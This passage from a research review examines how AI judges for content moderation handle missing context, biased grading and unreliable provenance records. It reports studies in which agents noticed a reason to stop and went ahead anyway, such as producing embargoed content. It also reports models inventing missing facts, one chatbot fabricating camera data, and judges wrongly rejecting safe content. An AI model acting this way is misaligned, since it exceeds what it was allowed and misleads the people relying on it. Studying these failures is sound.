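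The test also relies on public policies, and a platform's internal practice can differ from them, as Meta's default removal of some graphic content shows. Meta's reviewers may already have a fixed answer for a case that the published rule leaves open.

### A prompt can turn abstention on or off

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, provide clearer evidence that the set-up affects whether a model abstains. They tested four open models with 28 prompt settings each, asking whether each of 3,263 German tweets was criminally relevant under Germany's insult and defamation laws. The strongest model, Gemma-4 26B, failed to give a usable answer 657 times, and 648 of those failures came from one setting.

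In that setting, Gnadt and colleagues divided the legal question into as many as six yes-or-no steps and gave no worked examples. The first step is whether the tweet is about a living person or a specific group. Many tweets use only "they" or "you", and on about a fifth of the tweets Gemma responded with a request for more information instead of "True" or "False" as instructed. When the researchers added example tweets, each with a verdict, Gemma nearly always gave a verdict too, even though the tweets it was judging were no clearer.

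The scoring did not reward the model for asking for missing context. Gnadt and colleagues left out unusable answers when they calculated accuracy, and the task had no label for an undecided case. Under German law, a court considering a disparaging factual claim would need evidence of whether it is true, which the tweet doesn't contain. The labelling scheme stops at that point, and the prompts classify such tweets as not criminally relevant. When a step was undecided, the researchers also defaulted to "not criminally relevant", on the principle that doubt favours the accused. They note that the opposite default would also be defensible for a tool that flags posts for human review.

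Instructions can also increase abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, since replaced by newer ones, on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Models abstained more when the system prompt, the standing instructions they receive before the user's question, described the situations in which they should not answer. They did not abstain much more often on answerable questions.

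Questions with incomplete background were among the hardest. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram but the dog's weight is missing. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, models almost never abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained on far fewer incomplete questions after the stage in which they learn to imitate example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those conversations rarely included an incomplete question, which would make this a larger version of what happened to Gemma.

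### Recognizing a gap and acting on it

To abstain, a model has to both recognize that a fact is missing and hold back from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. These versions often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

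Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities separately in *Sufficient Context*. They studied systems that search for relevant text before answering a question, and called the text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, classified 93% of 115 difficult cases the same way as human labellers.

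The same model was far less careful when it had to answer questions itself. It abstained on every question without retrieved text, but on only 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of that fall was justified because the text often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when it did not. A caption could have a similar effect on an AI judge, since "Day three" makes the post look complete while adding almost nothing to the photograph of the wound.

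The 93% is much better than any result in *RuleSafe-VL*, where the prompt also included a direct question about sufficiency. One reason may be that a model can check whether Ali's place of residence is in a text by searching the text, but to see that "Day three" is insufficient, it has to think of an unmentioned purpose and work out that this purpose would trigger an exception. The failures in *RuleSafe-VL* are therefore probably failures to recognize that context is missing as well as failures to abstain.

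Joren and colleagues also found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient, usually because they knew the answer from training and sometimes because they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. An AI judge could use knowledge from training to identify where a picture came from, as with the napalm photograph, but not to work out why a stranger posted a picture this morning. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in moderation, where there may be only two verdicts. A judge that never noticed missing context could still be right about half the time on balanced cases.

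Whether the context was sufficient didn't determine whether an answer would be right, so Joren and colleagues combined a separate model's sufficiency label with the answering model's own confidence. For some models, this raised the share of answered questions they got right by 2–10%. A moderation system could similarly have one model check for missing facts before another rules.

Models that interpret images and video show the same split. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested such models on physics questions about synthetic videos. According to *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), it found that models encode the need to abstain but don't express it in their answers. *TRAPSBench* counts a hedged reply such as "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. That is also the right standard for an AI judge, because a hedged ruling against a post still gets the post removed.

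*Dr. No* (2026) tried to use the internal signal. LLaVA 1.6, an older and smaller image model, rarely abstained, whether or not the picture supported an answer. Adjusting its internal features made it better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than a prompt did. Methods that relied on an uncertainty score mostly made it abstain more often on all kinds of questions, including ones it could have answered.

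### When the user leaves out a detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending payments with software tools. Each of the 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for instance because the user left out something necessary or because two records conflict. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly handled both versions of 59.5% of the tasks. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should not have.

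Gemini held back on 76% of the tasks with a missing detail here, counting only those whose complete version it had handled correctly, but it recognized just 8% of underdetermined cases in *RuleSafe-VL*. GPT-5.4's figures were 67% and 25%. The measures aren't the same, but the gaps are too large to ignore. An agent can't easily complete a booking when a detail is missing, whereas a moderation model can always return a verdict without knowing the poster's purpose.

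Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. In one task, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, but the official register gave it as 2025. A moderation model would face a similar conflict if a caption placed a video in a Tehran hospital and an earlier copy placed it elsewhere. Many agents found the problem and continued anyway. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. GPT-5.4, for example, mentioned that a document was marked "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

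The seriousness of a possible mistake also had little effect on how often the models declined. They declined 63% of the time when acting would change something, such as sending money, and 62% of the time when it would only produce a report. Chow's rule implies that a judge should withhold its verdict more readily as the loss from an error grows, but a platform probably can't rely on a model to do this for more harmful posts unless the platform sets the threshold itself.

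Neither *RuleSafe-VL* nor *AGENTABSTAIN* tested a model newer than May 2026, and earlier trends don't clearly show how later models would score. Over successive versions, accuracy on tasks where the model should hold back rose by 13 percentage points for Claude models and 22 for Gemini models. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at holding back.

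## Experiments: do models judge well once context is supplied?

Asking a poster for a missing fact, or sending the case to someone who knows it, helps only if the fact changes the verdict and the judge then uses it properly. The results in *RuleSafe-VL* were discouraging on the second condition, but those from experiments on chatbot requests, hate speech and art are more mixed.

### How far context changes the verdict

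*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 450 requests that look harmful a safe context and an unsafe one. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that describes an exchange of information by who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. For instance, a request for lock-picking instructions could come from a trainee on a locksmith's course or from someone trying to get into a former partner's flat. About 21 people rated each of the 900 combinations, and the majority verdict served as the right answer.

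The context had a statistically significant effect on the raters (p < 0.0001), but the effect wasn't necessarily large. With about 18,900 ratings, a gap of three percentage points between the two kinds of context would be enough to produce that p-value. Sun and colleagues call the influence substantial, and write in their plain-language summary that people judge a response "very differently depending on the situation". But they chose contexts that push judgments in opposite directions, so the experiment shows that context can change a verdict but doesn't show how often it would do so on a platform.

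Context can also change the grade given to the same answer. In Kempermann and colleagues' study of health and money advice, graders who knew nothing about the user rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, while graders who knew the user was highly vulnerable rated the same answers 3.

### How closely the judges followed

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page compares the verdicts of seven AI judges with those of the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority on 89% of items, Llama 3 70B on 86%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 81%. GPT-4o had the lowest agreement, at 78%. All these models are at least two years old, so their ranking matters less than what the scores mean.

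A judge that ignores context gives the same verdict on both versions of a request, so if the human majority changes between the versions, it gets exactly one of them right. Its best possible score is therefore 1 − f/2, where f is the share of requests on which the majority changes. If f were 20%, such a judge could score 90% and beat Claude. If f were 60%, it could score at most 70%, which would mean all seven judges used the context. Context had a substantial influence on people, so Claude probably did use it, but we can't establish that from the headline figure alone.

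Sun and colleagues found that models, particularly commercial ones, disagreed notably with people in the safe contexts, so the typical mistake was to reject an answer that most raters accepted.

For a platform, that is likely to be the more harmful kind of mistake. In the example of the dying man's video, if posters always answer truthfully but the judge misapplies the answer for a share e of both innocent and violating posts, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 + 8.8e. This is lower than the 1.8 for leaving the video up only if e is below about 15%. Claude's error rate in *CASE-Bench* is below that threshold, and GPT-4o's is above it. If the judge's only errors are removals of innocent posts, asking has the lower expected loss until the judge gets 19% of those posts wrong; if its only errors are leaving violating posts up, the threshold is 72% of those posts.

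Treating the majority as the truth also hides how close the vote was. A vote of 11 to 10 counts the same as a vote of 21 to 0, even though a judge that sides with the 10 may have read the context correctly.

An average over single items can also hide the fact that a judge handles one context well and its opposite badly. *OpenSafeIntent* avoids this by using 115 sets of three matched prompts, one benign, one dual-use and one malicious, and counting a set as a success only if the model responds safely to all three. A model that is safe on 90% of the prompts could be safe on anywhere from 70% to 90% of the sets, depending on how many of its failures fall in the same sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

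The test covers chatbots that answer requests, not judges, but one of its results may also apply to judges. Models were most consistent on requests for plans and procedures, where the danger is easy to see, and much less consistent on requests for explanations and troubleshooting. They may have been responding only partly to the intent behind a request and partly to how dangerous it looked.

### Which details sway a judge

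A judge can be sensitive to context and still respond to the wrong parts of it. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) tested for this with conjoint experiments, which vary several features of an item randomly and independently. Comparing people's choices across many items shows how much each feature matters by itself.

The items were images of invented posts made to look like posts on X (formerly Twitter). A companion paper, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025), describes how they were made. There were fifty texts and fifty user profiles, with ten profiles each for Black women, Black men, white women, white men and anonymous accounts. A post could contain one of six insults and slurs or none of them, with or without a swear word. Another user might agree, disagree or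 not reply, and the post had either few likes or many. The combinations make 210,000 posts. The 1,854 participants, all American adults, read a short hate speech policy, then each saw fifteen pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair that was more likely to break the policy.

Larger and more advanced models made context-sensitive judgments close to people's. Biases about demographic groups and particular words remained, though, and were worse in smaller models. Some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of the poster's identity. Davidson could use a prompt to increase the models' sensitivity to context but not to eliminate it.

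That last result is awkward because a platform would want its judge to consider the poster's identity when judging a reclaimed slur but ignore it when judging "all immigrants are vermin". An instruction to ignore identity will probably not work completely. Davidson saw something similar in the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When two posts were equally offensive, the model considered other details, including how much engagement each had received, although engagement was not part of the policy.

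Agreement with people is also a limited standard, since people have their own biases. Because everyone had to choose between two posts, the experiment measures how a model ranks posts but not its threshold for removing them. A model could rank posts exactly as people do and still remove twice as many as they would.

Other work suggests that a judge's use of context should be tested separately. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *Between Rules and Reality*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and varied the circumstances. Nearly all the models changed their judgments in response, but the changes in circumstances that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most. A model that agreed with people on the basic dilemma did not necessarily react to new circumstances as they did. Some moderation systems hardly react to context at all. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are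 inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation model treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group.

Davidson's companion paper also proposes using long reasoning to pick out posts for human review. When both posts in a pair used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, and three reasoning models wrote far more reasoning than usual. This method may work for posts whose visible features are hard to weigh against each other. It is less promising for an uncaptioned photograph of a lesion, because a model that doesn't notice that the purpose is unstated has no reason to think for longer.

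### Classifiers and artistic nudity

Older moderation systems could not use context even when a platform had it, because they received only the image. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on art in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, testing three public nudity classifiers, including one used by Yahoo and one built by the dating app Bumble. The most telling of their three image sets contains 143 contemporary works that online platforms had removed. It came from Don't Delete Art, a campaign group that includes Emma Shapiro, the artist in the dispute over nipple stickers.

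| Share of images flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo) | Private Detector (Bumble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 artworks that platforms had removed | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Bumble's classifier flagged the fewest artworks, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive about nudity, not better at recognizing art. All three classifiers agreed on only 60 of the 143 removed works. Two of them flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. Yahoo's flagged half of the female nudes made before 1800, which should be among the easiest cases for anyone who can look up a painting's date.

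The study counts every artwork as safe, but a platform's rules may not. Two thirds of the removed works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and the photographs, like Shapiro's stickers, may fall outside an exception for paintings and sculptures. Some of the "false positives" could therefore be correct under the platforms' rules.

Riccio and colleagues then tried CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together, and found that it classified artistic nudity significantly better. This supports giving a judge text as well as images. For the museum's painting and its AI-generated copy, text would help only if it revealed where the image came from.

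### When context conflicts with training

Current models can process a caption and a long policy, but they also have a learned sense of what is unsafe. Alloula and colleagues tested how 13 AI judges combine that sense with new information. In one experiment, the prompts referred to slang and events that had appeared after the models' training, so their safety was hard to judge without an explanation. Adding explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. On prompts in four other languages, explaining local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the models had already learned most of them. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

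These explanations only helped a judge understand a prompt. A second experiment changed the rules. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new rules, but they changed about 5%. Their accuracy under the original rules was about the same whether or not they had seen those rules, which suggests that they had been relying on their training.

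The judges seem able to apply the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the verdicts moved more than twice as much. A platform whose classifier keeps removing breast cancer photographs despite a written exception could try the same simple change by asking the model to sort posts into neutrally labelled categories, without mentioning safety.

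Detailed rules had a much larger effect in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding the specific rules and exceptions for each label roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The two results are compatible if Bluesky's rules mostly refine distinctions that models already make, while the rules written by Alloula and colleagues overturned such distinctions. An exception for medical nudity could do either, depending on how strongly a model has learned to associate nipples with danger.

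With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, a large improvement on the 0.22 of Bluesky's own moderation system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules. Gemini found about 18 of them but also flagged about 15 posts that broke no rules, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and scientific bodies. This is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence of how the models would treat private people who post the same things.

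Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 still disagreed about sexual images when given more policy text. Qwen 3.5 often chose "porn" where Gemma 4 chose "sexual" or "figurative", and they tended to cite different rules when they disagreed. On borderline nudity, a long policy may only give each model a rule to support the label it would have chosen anyway.

Models built as safety filters were the worst at applying the rules. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it is based on, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. In *RuleSafe-VL*, LLaVAGuard failed completely on rules that override other rules. Safety training may teach a model to respond so strongly to a nipple or a wound that an exception has little effect. A platform that depends on exceptions for medicine, news or art should probably test a general model before buying a specialized one.

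### Graders that disagree about intent and dislike abstention

Judges disagree about which requests need context, which makes it harder to decide when to supply it. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges label 300 requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The requests concerned automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemma 3 labelled 59% of the requests "dual-use", the label closest to "it depends who is asking", while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 14% that way. If a developer asked users for their purpose whenever the judge applied that label, they would ask about four times as many questions with Gemma 3 as with Claude Haiku 4.5.

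The judges agreed much more about violence and crime, where none of them called more than 8% of requests safe. So they differed most where the harm was least obvious. The study gave the judges no information about the users, and it would be useful to know whether they would disagree less with it.

A judge can also have all the evidence it needs to recognize a justified abstention and still mark it down. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test in which a judge reads a source document and picks the better of two responses based on it. The judge must pick the better response in both orders to be counted correct, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55%.

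In one part of the test, the document doesn't answer the question. One response admits this and the other makes up an answer. The judges did far worse here than when the document did contain the answer and the wrong response was the one that abstained.

| Judge | Answer is in the document | Answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
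| Skywork-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |

The last two are models trained specifically to judge other models' output. Skywork's 11.2% is well below chance, so it must have systematically favoured either invented answers or responses in a particular position. Xu and colleagues think that judges are biased towards responses with substance, and that training as a judge may have made this worse. All these models have newer successors, but the risk applies to judge models generally. If a developer used such a grader to check a moderation model, the moderation model's score would fall each time it correctly judged the evidence insufficient to decide a case.

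Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations six judges gave for their correct choices. When only choices made for the right reason counted, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A judge that reaches the right verdict on a wound photograph because the image is blurry has not used the caption and may fail on a sharper photograph.

### Would better reading make abstention unnecessary?

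There is a good argument that models would mostly judge well if given the full context. In the case reports, the post usually contained the deciding fact, and the error was in reading it. A model from 2024 already agreed with people on 89% of *CASE-Bench*, and newer ones handle images, captions and long policies together. On this view, a platform should spend its money on giving its judge the whole post and testing whether the judge applies the policy exceptions.

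The argument is strong for posts that carry their own context but doesn't apply to the rest. Take a hypothetical set of 100 posts whose verdicts depend on purpose. Eighty have a caption that makes the purpose clear. The other 20 have no caption, and 6 of them break the rules. A judge that misreads one caption in ten and leaves up every post without one makes 8 errors on the captioned posts and 6 on the others. A model that read captions perfectly would avoid the 8, but even the best model could avoid the other 6 only by asking, deferring or investigating. Nobody has published the real split between the two kinds of post, which would settle much of the dispute.

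These experiments can't settle whether models judge well once they have context, because in most of them the researchers give the judge the deciding fact in a short statement. A moderation model might have to find that fact in the account's older posts, a reply from the poster or a linked article, and then recognize that it matters. Xu and colleagues found that judges became less accurate and less consistent as the documents and responses grew longer, and that response length had the larger effect. A judge that does well with one sentence about purpose might therefore do much worse with a year of somebody's posts.

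The main tests also did not let a judge abstain. Davidson's instructions to the reasoning models included "Never refuse to answer", and in the Bluesky study every post was either safe or in breach of some rule. A judge could score well on such a test and still rule just as confidently without the context.

The context supplied in *CASE-Bench* was also true, so a judge that accepted every stated purpose would do very well on it. The same judge would also accept every false caption. Alloula and colleagues warn that the more readily a judge adapts to new information, the more easily wrong information can mislead it.

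## Can provenance records and stated purposes be trusted?

Some captions and explanations on a platform are false, so a judge has to decide how much to trust each piece of context it receives. The best protected kind of context is a signed record of a file's history, which a camera, editing program or image generator can attach to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for these records and calls them Content Credentials.

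### What the signature covers

Suppose a photographer takes the picture of the bodies in the morgue with a camera that supports the standard. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA (2026) specification, the camera writes a list of statements about the picture, such as camera details and the GPS location. It also calculates a hash, a string that changes if anyone alters the part of the file it covers. The camera then signs the list with a secret key and stores both the list and the signature in the file.

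A program called a validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an approved issuer. If a picture editor crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the original. The records then form a chain from the camera to the published version.

The signature normally belongs to the device or software, not to the person using it. A photographer or news agency can add a separate signature, which CAWG's companion standard, *Identity Assertion*, treats as independent of the tool's.

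If everything works, a valid record proves that a known signer made these statements about this file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. It does not prove that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) notes in its own guide to the standard. The record would still be valid if the bodies in the morgue were actors. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

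A valid record from an image generator shows that the copy of the museum's nude is AI-generated, so Meta's rule applies. A record from the museum's camera shows only that a camera took the picture, so the judge would still need the museum's catalogue to know that the photographed object was a real painting.

No record can show why someone is sharing an image now. If the account that relished the deaths reposts the human rights group's file unaltered, both posts have the same valid record. A record can still help indirectly by contradicting a caption. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) proposes checking whether the time and place of an image fit the news story it illustrates. A judge could do the same for a video whose caption places it in a Tehran hospital in January, and a mismatch would be a good reason to investigate.

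### How the chain breaks

Most provenance records disappear through ordinary use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the causes. C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the record in an online store, where a validator can find it using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a set of features calculated from the image). Because fingerprints also match near-duplicates, C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

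An attacker can also make a false record look valid. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard doesn't require validators to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked. A tester had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, though another company's tool reported it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location in a photograph from a Google phone, and a validator didn't detect the change because the phone had left the location outside the protected part of the file.

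A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. The same image file, from a pilot project of Arizona's secretary of state, passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

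Young and colleagues are more hopeful, as might be expected since their company helped to found C2PA. They think that a signed record combined with an invisible watermark can give high-confidence results under defined conditions, but that an ordinary offline camera can't without secure hardware. They also warn of attacks that make authentic pictures look synthetic. Under Meta's rule on digital nudity, such an attack could get the museum's painting taken down.

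These weaknesses matter little for the cancer charity's photograph, since hardly anyone has a motive to forge its history, but they matter much more for war footage, where governments and armed groups do.

### Do platforms keep the records?

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters confirmed that a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora had a Content Credential, then posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to see.

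That was a single clip, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The table gives the results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, with details from IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. IPTC is a standards body for the news industry, and some companies mark AI-made images with its older tag instead of a C2PA record.

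| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Which records it picked up |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) | The IPTC tag, but apparently not C2PA records |

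Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, so membership evidently doesn't guarantee that a platform reads the records. TikTok joined the same committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

These audits measured what users could see. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and use some of it only internally. A platform's AI judge could therefore receive a record at upload that no viewer sees. But once the platform strips the record, anyone who downloads and reposts the image will upload a file without it. A judge could then recover the record only through a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to it.

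A judge should give little weight to a missing label. Suppose half the images in a queue are AI-generated and the platform never labels a genuine photograph by mistake. At Instagram's labeling rate, an unlabeled image still has a 46% chance of being AI-generated. At LinkedIn's rate, the chance falls to 25%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. A missing provenance record is even weaker evidence if uploading strips records from genuine and synthetic files alike. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that missing credentials leave an image's origin unresolved, yet the World Privacy Forum warns that their absence can lower trust in the image. A judge that trusted such images less would penalize witnesses whose phones are too old to attach credentials.

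### Chatbots that guess where a photograph came from

When an image has no provenance record, a judge could try to work out where it came from using the picture itself and a web search. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this on seven chatbots in 2025, using ten photographs by professional photojournalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but it got all three right only a little over a quarter of the time.

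A person could have found most of these facts by following the links from a reverse image search. The chatbots generally generated a description of the photograph and searched for that. This worked once for Perplexity, which identified a flood in Valencia from a number plate, the architecture and the muddy water. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" shirt and placed the flood in Venice.

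Each chatbot also called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated. GPT-5 did so for a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, partly because it had found no copy in the news. This is the same mistake as treating a missing credential as evidence of a fake. Copilot invented an entire investigation, including camera data that the file did not contain.

The chatbots could abstain throughout the test, and they declined to answer or expressed doubt more often when their extended research features were off. Turning those features on produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. A longer search could therefore make an AI judge more likely to rule without making it more accurate.

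In August 2025, users of X asked Grok about a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms. Grok identified her as a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, explain that she was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and that a photographer for the news agency AFP took the picture in Gaza City on 2 August. People accused a French politician of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph. Grok eventually admitted the error, then repeated it the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from Mistral, also placed the girl in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

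The technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach told AFP that the picture alone could have come from several countries. A judge with only the picture would have been right to abstain and look for the original publication. A moderation model that made Grok's mistake could have removed a true report about hunger because it took the photograph to be old and misleading. Grok made similar errors with at least two other pictures of children in Gaza. It placed one in Yemen in 2016, and the German broadcaster DW found that it had placed another in Iraq in 2014.

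Chatbots also make the opposite error. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report that Gemini and Copilot had called an image of a protest genuine, although a Google Gemini model had generated it. Tests can also reward guessing. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a trial in which the research group Bellingcat asked 24 models to locate holiday photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. A model that made no attempt got 0, so it could never gain by abstaining.

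All the chatbots in the Tow Center's test now have successors, and those that run a true reverse image search should do much better on published photographs. They will still find no match for a picture that a witness took an hour ago and posted nowhere else.

### When a user claims a profession

The evidence on stated purposes comes mainly from chatbots that give advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave models the same mental health cases with the asker presented as a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients but in only 66% of answers to clinicians. For questions about medication, the rate for clinicians was 58%.

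Some of this change is sensible, since a psychiatrist doesn't need to be told to seek psychiatric help. But an unverified description of the user as a clinician was enough to remove a common safeguard from many answers. The study measured advice, and a moderation model might react more or less strongly to a caption that mentions a medical job.

Claims of authority can also make models agree with false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which a user's authoritative role or more certain wording made models more inclined to go along with the user. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) attaches the same false medical claim to four roles, from a layperson who "read online" about it to a physician who can "tell you" it is true. The physician is better qualified but also sounds surer, so the two influences are easy to confuse. A test of AI judges would need to vary role and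 certainty separately, and it should include journalists, whose claims matter more for war footage.

Anthropic's constitution offers some help by advising an AI to choose the best policy for everyone who might send the same message. A claim to be a doctor changes who is in that group, but it doesn't prove that this user is a doctor. The best response still depends on how much harm people who lie about being doctors could do.

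OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. That division applies to instructions, but a platform could draw a similar line for factual claims. It might accept a poster's word as enough to lift a warning screen from a picture of surgery, but it should require evidence from somebody else before restoring a sexualized picture of a child.

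### What it costs to demand proof

A platform could demand proof instead of relying on a poster's word, but some honest people can't safely provide it. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and fears a hostile government. The photographer wants to show a link to a news agency without revealing their name. The agency would rather be unable to identify the photographer, so that nobody can force it to. Paquin explores signing under a pseudonym or anonymously, which could meet both needs. A bystander with no agency to vouch for them would gain less.

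A provenance record may identify someone even when it leaves out their name. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* introduces a report in which the human rights group describes seven scenarios in which provenance systems could expose people. In one fictional scenario quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, an organization removes identifying details from its footage of a conflict. The files still show which software signed them, and so few people in the region use it that a government can work out who was filming. WITNESS still supports provenance tools but wants better safeguards for them.

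Patients would often have to reveal something more private than the picture to prove why they shared it. A woman who posts a photo of her mastectomy scar would have to send the platform her medical records to prove that she had cancer. The father in San Francisco would have had to send Google his son's medical records, and his experience with the police report suggests that even good evidence might not have helped.

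In the running example, suppose the platform demands proof of purpose for the video of the dying man, at the usual loss of 0.5 for asking. Suppose also that no violator can produce proof, and that a share s of honest posters can't or won't. If the platform removes every unproven copy, the expected loss is 0.5 + 7s. Leaving the video up without asking has an expected loss of 1.8, so demanding proof is worse when s is above about 19%.

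If the platform instead puts unproven copies behind a permanent warning screen, the expected loss is 1.1 + 0.7s, which is better than removal when s is above about 10%. Once s passes about 29%, screening every copy without asking for proof is better still, with an expected loss of 1.3. These figures exclude the danger to a witness whom the proof identifies, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

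### How much each kind of context should count

The value of a piece of context depends on how much more common it is among honest posters than among violators. The next table uses invented shares, and each row starts from the same 30% probability of a violation as before.

| Context | Honest posters who have it | Violators who have it | Probability of a violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record of when and where the video began | 10% | 10% | 30% |
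| Caption that condemns the killing | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| Account with years of news reporting | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Innocent purpose given in reply to a question | 100% | 50% | 18% |

An AI judge should rely heavily on a verified record to establish a file's provenance, but hardly at all to infer why someone shared it. The record changes nothing in the table, because people who gloat over a video can share the same signed file as people who report it. It could still be enough to decide the case of the AI-generated nude, or to show that a caption gives the wrong year.

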